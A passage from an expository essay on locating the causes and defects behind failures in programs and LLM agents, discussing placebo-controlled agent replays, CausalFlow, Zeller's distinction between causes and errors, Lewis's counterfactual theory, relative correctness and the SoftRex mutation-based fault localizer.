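The last row scores −60 because the diagnoser replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. Its placebo repeated the original refund at step 42 and let the agent continue, which amounts to redrawing the email at step 43. This alone rescued three of five runs. Repeating the original action at step 34 rescued none, although the agent could then write a new email too. Five runs are too few to be sure why, but restarting earlier also gives the agent chances to replace correct later refunds with wrong ones.

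This may be why the filter did not remove all luck. After the first irreversible action, the agents in the 62 failures recovered on their own only 3.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a diagnoser would have got credit for these successes.

### Three attempts at every step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a failed run instead of relying on a diagnoser to pick one. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. If several work, the method keeps the one that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical research.

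These results are weaker evidence of causation than ReplayRCA's, because CausalFlow has no placebo. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and a new continuation from any of them would succeed by luck 10% of the time. With three attempts at each step, the chance that at least one of the 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The method would probably identify some step as the cause even if none of the corrections helped.

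Luck matters less for the programming tasks, where CausalFlow can run the corrected program. For the two sets of web tasks, a language model only predicts whether the changed run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of these two sets by hand and judged 91% and 86% to be correct.

The model that proposes the corrections also sees the right answer, but is told not to use it directly. When the researchers withheld the answer, the repair rate on a set of hard search questions fell from 22% of failures to about 1%. A correction that gives the agent the answer can make the run succeed at almost any step, even if the agent made no mistake there.

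### Whether a rescue identifies the cause

If a replacement action clearly does better than its placebo, the original action was a but-for cause of the failure in the contrastive sense, meaning that the run failed because the agent took the original action rather than the replacement. When only some continuations succeed, the claim is that the original action made failure more likely than the replacement would have, as with other unreliable programs. Neither claim implies that the failure began at that step.

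Canale and Soulis make this point with an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 could make the run succeed. Both steps are but-for causes, and the first leads to the second. ReplayRCA accepts either answer, which is reasonable for someone who needs a repair that works. Someone who wants to stop the agent from making the same mistake in other tasks would learn more from step 5.

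Replacing a step can rescue a run even if the agent did nothing wrong at that step. Suppose the same agent correctly looks up an order at step 20. If we make it read the policy instead, it may look up the order afterwards and issue the right refund. The lookup then passes the test, but so would most other steps between 5 and 40, because the agent wasn't reading the policy at those steps either.

A programmer can check for this by trying several replacements at the same step. If reading the policy makes the run succeed but other sensible actions don't, the missing information explains the failure better than the lookup does. Such cases seem to be common. In ReplayRCA, 419 diagnoses had the agent read something it had skipped, and they scored +41.1 on average, compared with +46.5 for the 373 that had it redo a faulty operation. Naagarajan and Streif draw a stricter conclusion about agents that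 stop too early. They say the run has no decisive step if the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped.

A failed rescue doesn't rule out a step either. The replacement may have been a bad one, or the run may contain a second mistake that is enough to make it fail, like the program that crashes at line 90 once someone fixes line 40. For 5 of the 62 runs in ReplayRCA, no model ever produced a rescue. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Testing this would require replacing two or more actions in the same run, but ReplayRCA allows only one.

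## Telling the defect from the other causes

When the compiler GCC crashed on the ten-line program `fail.c`, the characters `+ 1.0` were a but-for cause of the crash, even though they are legal C and a compiler should accept them. To find the defect, a programmer has to know which causes are also errors, meaning deviations from what is correct, and she can't learn that by running the program again.

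### Causes and errors

Zeller treats causes and errors as separate matters. An e-mail virus, for example, causes the damage to a computer, but the e-mail that carries it contains no error, because an e-mail may contain anything. Something can also be wrong without having caused the failure:

| | Cause of the failure | Not a cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | The circular link in GCC's tree | The write outside the array in `sample` |
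| **Not an error** | The characters `+ 1.0` in `fail.c` | The version number that a program prints when it starts |

The circular link is an error because it breaks a rule that GCC's trees must follow. The sorting program `sample` should not write outside its array either, but it would have printed 0 11 even without that write.

Zeller (2005) argues in *When Abstraction Fails* that experiments can easily locate causes, while errors are generally impossible to locate. We can usually tell whether the input was valid and whether the output is wrong. If a valid input leads to a wrong output, the program as a whole is wrong. But few rules define what is correct between input and output. Types prevent a program from storing text where a number belongs, and tools can detect common mistakes such as writing outside an array, but nothing states what most variables should contain at each step. Without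 such a rule, a programmer can't tell exactly when the state first went wrong, and therefore which line made it wrong.

A programmer could write a specification that covers every variable at every moment, but it would be as complicated as the program and as likely to contain mistakes. In practice, she decides what is right while reading the code, and the defect is wherever the old code differs from the corrected code. Zeller concludes that "locating a defect is equivalent to writing a correct program".

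In `sample`, line 35 calls the sorting routine with `argc`, which the routine stores in `size`. The call is wrong if `size` means the number of cells to sort, but if it means that number plus one, the call is right and the loop inside the routine goes one cell too far. You can't tell from the 43 lines which meaning the programmer intended. If ten other programs called the routine with the exact number of cells, line 35 would be the obvious place for the repair. But this would be evidence about what people expect of the routine, which no experiment on the failing run could supply.

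Formal specifications make the search easier where they exist. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer specifies what the code must do and a tool tries to prove that it does. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) uses these specifications to list suspicious lines. The list included the original faulty line in 89.7% of the programs, although the method sometimes marks a whole block of code rather than a single line.

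Someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. *Execution-free Program Repair* (2024) presents a tool that accepts a repair if the repaired program passes verification. A repair can pass by weakening the postcondition, the statement of what must be true when a routine finishes. For example, a sorting routine that no longer has to sort its input is easy to verify but useless. Weakening a postcondition is sometimes justified, so the researchers check the accepted repairs by hand.

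### What a repair proves

Zeller also writes that "the proof of the error is in the fix". He means that nobody can know that something caused a failure until they change it and the failure goes away. This is a sound rule for causes, but a change can remove a failure without correcting an error. For example, when Zeller lowers `argc` by one at the start of the failing run of `sample`, the program prints 11, which removes the zero but also the 14.

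That change is easy to reject because the output is still wrong. Each change in the next table gives the right output for 11 and 14, but the last column shows why one successful run is not enough. The results in that column assume that the cell after the array holds 0 when the user types 2000 and 3000, as it did for 11 and 14.

| Change to `sample` | Output for 11 14 | Output for 9 8 7 | Output for 2000 3000 |
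|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 11 | 7 8 9 | 0 2000 |
| Add a cell to the array and store 1961 in it | 11 14 | 7 8 9 | 1961 2000 |
| Add a cell and store the largest possible integer in it | 11 14 | 7 8 9 | 2000 3000 |
| Stop the sorting loop one cell earlier | 11 14 | 7 8 9 | 2000 3000 |
| Pass `argc - 1` on line 35 | 11 14 | 7 8 9 | 2000 3000 |

Storing 1961 only masks the failure, and more tests would reveal this because the failure returns when the user types a larger number. The other three changes all sort every input correctly, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Many programmers would call the change that uses the largest integer a trick, since the program still sorts a cell that holds none of the user's numbers. Their objection concerns how hard the code is to understand and maintain, not what caused the output 0 11.

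Zeller accepts that the change that proves a cause may not be the best repair. He recommends the most general repair available, even if it means rewriting other parts of the program. He also describes a programmer who finds that a function in another company's library does not work as specified. The company says she is using it wrongly and refuses to change it, so she alters her own code to avoid the problem. Her change stops the failure, but people can still disagree about whether the error was in her code or in the library.

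### Checks that nobody wrote

Many defects consist of missing code. Suppose a program loads a corrupt file and crashes because the loading function did not check the file. A check would have rejected the file and prevented the crash, so the missing check is a but-for cause. But the program also would not have crashed if the function that used the data, the tool that downloaded the file, or the operating system had made a check. Each of these missing checks is a but-for cause, and a programmer could always list more.

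Lewis's 1973 theory was about events, and a check that nobody wrote is not an event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later extended the theory to absences, such as a gardener's failure to water plants. The extended theory allows too many causes. If your flowers die while you are on holiday, watering by either the gardener or the Queen would have saved them. Yet most people blame the gardener and would not say that the Queen's failure to water the flowers caused their death.

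One explanation is that a cause must depart from what is normal. The gardener was supposed to water the flowers, or usually did, while nobody expected the Queen to. On this view, norms help determine what causes what. Lewis left such selection out of his theory. He thought that the gardener and the Queen both caused the flowers to die by not watering them, and that mentioning the Queen is misleading but not false. Listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, so mentioning her suggests that she had some duty to water the flowers.

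Documentation can give a function a responsibility like the gardener's. If the loading function is documented as accepting only valid files, we blame it for the missing check. Without documentation, the team that wrote the loading function and the team that uses its data might each think the check was the other's job. If a cause must break a norm, the teams then disagree about what caused the crash, and no experiment can settle the matter. On Lewis's view, they can agree that a check in either place would have prevented the crash, and disagree only about who should have written one.

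Lewis's view therefore suits debugging better, because it separates the question we can answer by rerunning the program from the one we can't. But on this view, calling something a cause barely narrows the search for missing code. We have to use norms to narrow it, even though a company's rules may differ from what its programmers usually do.

### Defining a defect by what the program gets right

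In *On faults and faulty programs*, Mili, Frias and Jaoua (2014) start from the fact that programmers can correct the same program in several ways, with different numbers of changes. The location and number of its defects, which they call "faults", are therefore not unique. In a presentation of the same work, Jaoua, Frias and Mili ask how many faults a program has if its repair consists of 20 new lines.

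In *Toward a theory of program repair* (2023), Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues find earlier definitions of a fault unhelpful. An IEEE standard defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition, but doesn't specify what makes a step incorrect. Another definition calls a fault the cause of an error in the program's state, so applying it requires a specification of the correct state at every step. Khaireddine and colleagues instead use Mili and colleagues' definition, which requires a specification only of what the whole program should do.

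Let R be the set of all pairs of an input and an acceptable output, and let P be the set of pairs that the program actually produces. The pairs in both sets, R ∩ P, are the cases that the program gets right, and dom(R ∩ P) is the set of inputs in those pairs. A changed program P′ is strictly more correct than P if

dom(R ∩ P′) ⊃ dom(R ∩ P),

which means that P′ handles correctly every input that P did, and at least one more. A part of a program is a fault if some replacement for it makes the program strictly more correct.

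Their example is a program that should add up the numbers a[1] to a[N] in an array that starts at a[0]:

```
i = 0; x = 0;
while (i < N) { x = x + a[i]; i = i + 1; }
```

It adds up the wrong cells:

| Change | Cells that the program adds up | When the sum is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | a[0] to a[N−1] | If a[0] equals a[N] |
| Start with `i = 1` | a[1] to a[N−1] | If a[N] is 0 |
| Continue while `i <= N` | a[0] to a[N] | If a[0] is 0 |
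| Both of these changes | a[1] to a[N] | Always |
| Read `a[i+1]` instead of `a[i]` | a[1] to a[N] | Always |
| All three changes | a[2] to a[N+1] | If the cell after the array equals a[1] |

Changing the starting value to `i = 1` does not repair the program by itself. If a[0] and a[N] are both 5, the original sum is right and the new one is too small. The starting value is therefore only part of a fault, which also includes the loop condition. The expression `a[i]` is a second fault. Repairing either fault makes the program correct, but repairing both makes it wrong again.

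The same two edits can also repair two separate faults. Suppose a program should set a[1] to a[N] to zero and leave a[0] alone, but it sets a[0] to a[N−1] to zero instead. It works only if a[0] and a[N] were already 0. Starting with `i = 1` removes the need for a[0] to be 0, and continuing while `i <= N` removes the need for a[N] to be 0, so each edit improves the program on its own.

The definition excludes `+ 1.0` because it is part of GCC's input, not part of GCC. It also rejects some of the changes that only mask the failure in `sample`. The original program gives the right output whenever the cell after the array is at least as large as every number the user types. If that cell held 7000, the program would sort 5000 and 6000 correctly, but a version that always puts 1961 there would sort them incorrectly, so it isn't more correct than the original.

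But the definition gives no way to choose among the changes that always work. Under it, the call on line 35 and the loop in the sorting routine are both faults. So is the line that makes the array, because we could replace it with code that adds a cell holding the largest integer. Even an absurd repair can make something a fault. If the printing code treated the input 11 14 as a special case and printed 11 14, the program would be right for one more input, so the printing code would be a fault. Khaireddine and colleagues limit such results by listing in advance the small changes they allow. The number of faults then depends on the list. If it contains only the changes to the starting value and the loop condition, for example, the adding program has one fault.

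Relative correctness is more useful for judging repairs. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, point out that most repair tools accept a changed program only if it passes every test, although removing one defect can't be expected to remove the others. They made three changes to a program that writes a number as the difference of two squares, then used a tool to produce 48 variants, each with one arithmetic operator replaced. None was correct, so a repair tool that accepted only correct programs would have stopped there. Two variants were more correct than the altered program on the test inputs, and one of these led to the correct program after two more replacements. The other did not lead to a correct program.

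Repairing defects one at a time does not always improve a program at each step. If one defect makes a program crash at line 40 on every input, and a second would make it crash at line 90 on every input, repairing only the first adds no correct results. By this definition, the two defects together are a fault, but neither is one by itself.

### Changing the code and counting the tests

Mutation-based fault localization makes many small changes to a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A line becomes more suspicious if changing it affects a failing test. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) presents SoftRex, a tool of this kind that scores code by its degree of responsibility for a failure.

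If a mutant makes the failing test pass, SoftRex uses Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(1 + k), where k is now the number of other pieces of code that had to change. If the test still fails but in a different way, such as with a different exception or a timeout, the responsibility is 0.5 for a single change. If other pieces of code had to change too, it is 0.5/(0.5 + k), or about 0.14 when k is 3.

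SoftRex then makes two adjustments:

score = responsibility × V / (1 + λ × distance)

V is the share of the previously passing tests that still pass, so a mutant that breaks a quarter of them loses a quarter of its score. The distance measures how much the mutant differs from the original code. The most successful version calculates it using CodeBERT, a language model that represents code as lists of numbers and tends to give similar code similar lists. λ sets how much the distance matters. Each piece of code gets the score of its best mutant.

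Here is how the responsibility and the penalty would work for three mutants of `sample`, if 11 14 is the failing test and there are 20 passing tests, 15 of them with numbers out of order:

| Mutant | Failing test | Responsibility | Passing tests broken | Responsibility × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 35 passes `argc - 1` | Passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line 18 never moves a number | Passes | 1 | 15 | 0.25 |
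| Line 32 never increases `i` | Runs out of time | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

The second mutant stops the program from sorting, which is harmless for 11 and 14 because they are already in order. We need the other tests to distinguish this mutant from the repair on line 35, because responsibility alone can't.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared SoftRex with eight other formulas on 827 real bugs from 17 Java projects in Defects4J, using the same mutants for all of them. The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all bugs of 1 divided by the defect's rank, so a defect in first place counts as 1 and one in tenth place as 1/10. The best of the other formulas was BLMu, which also subtracts points for broken tests.

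| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Defects in first place | Defects in the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility alone | 0.269 | 50 | 284 | 45.9 |
| Responsibility with the penalty | 0.335 | 75 | 311 | 47.6 |
| SoftRex with both adjustments | 0.349 | 103 | 301 | 48.1 |
| BLMu | 0.301 | 89 | 270 | 45.6 |

SoftRex ranks more defects near the top than BLMu does, but its average rank is slightly worse, so it must rank some other defects much lower than BLMu does. Nearly two thirds of the defects are outside SoftRex's top ten.

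SoftRex's advantage also depends heavily on one project, the JavaScript compiler Closure, where it ranked 14 defects first and 55 in the top ten, compared with 0 and 2 for BLMu. In the other 16 projects together, each method ranked 89 defects first, and BLMu had more in the top ten, 268 to 246. The results are therefore weak evidence that responsibility is a better starting point than BLMu's formula.

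The comparison between versions of SoftRex is more informative, because the version that used responsibility alone did worst in nearly all the projects. Passing tests record part of what the program should do, and adding this information raised the mean reciprocal rank by a quarter. This fits Zeller's view that experiments can find causes, but that picking out the defect among them requires a standard of correctness.

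However, the penalty may have helped partly by breaking ties. All the mutants in this experiment changed a single line, so k was always 0 and the responsibility for a failing test could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Many lines had the same score, so almost any sensible way of separating them would have improved the ranking. Using the distance from CodeBERT without the penalty put 93 defects in first place, compared with 75 for the penalty without the distance. A preference for small changes is closer to Zeller's search for a minimal difference than to a rule about what the program should do.

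A second experiment used SoftRex's own search, which changes large blocks of code first and then divides the blocks that affect the failing test. On the tested bugs from the Math project, this search needed 7,126 mutants instead of 19,565, and its mean reciprocal rank was slightly higher, at 0.247 instead of 0.226. On the tested Gson bugs, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.482 to 0.018.

SoftRex also differs from the plain but-for test by giving credit for any changed outcome, which helps when a failure has a backup cause. Suppose a program crashes at line 40 and would otherwise crash at line 90. Repairing the first defect changes where the program crashes, so SoftRex gives that defect a responsibility of 0.5, while the plain test would give it none. But a mutant that makes the program hang before line 40 also gets 0.5, even if the line it changed was correct. The penalty removes this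 credit if the mutant also makes the passing tests hang. If only the failing test runs that line, there is no passing result to indicate that the line was correct, so the line keeps nearly all of its score.
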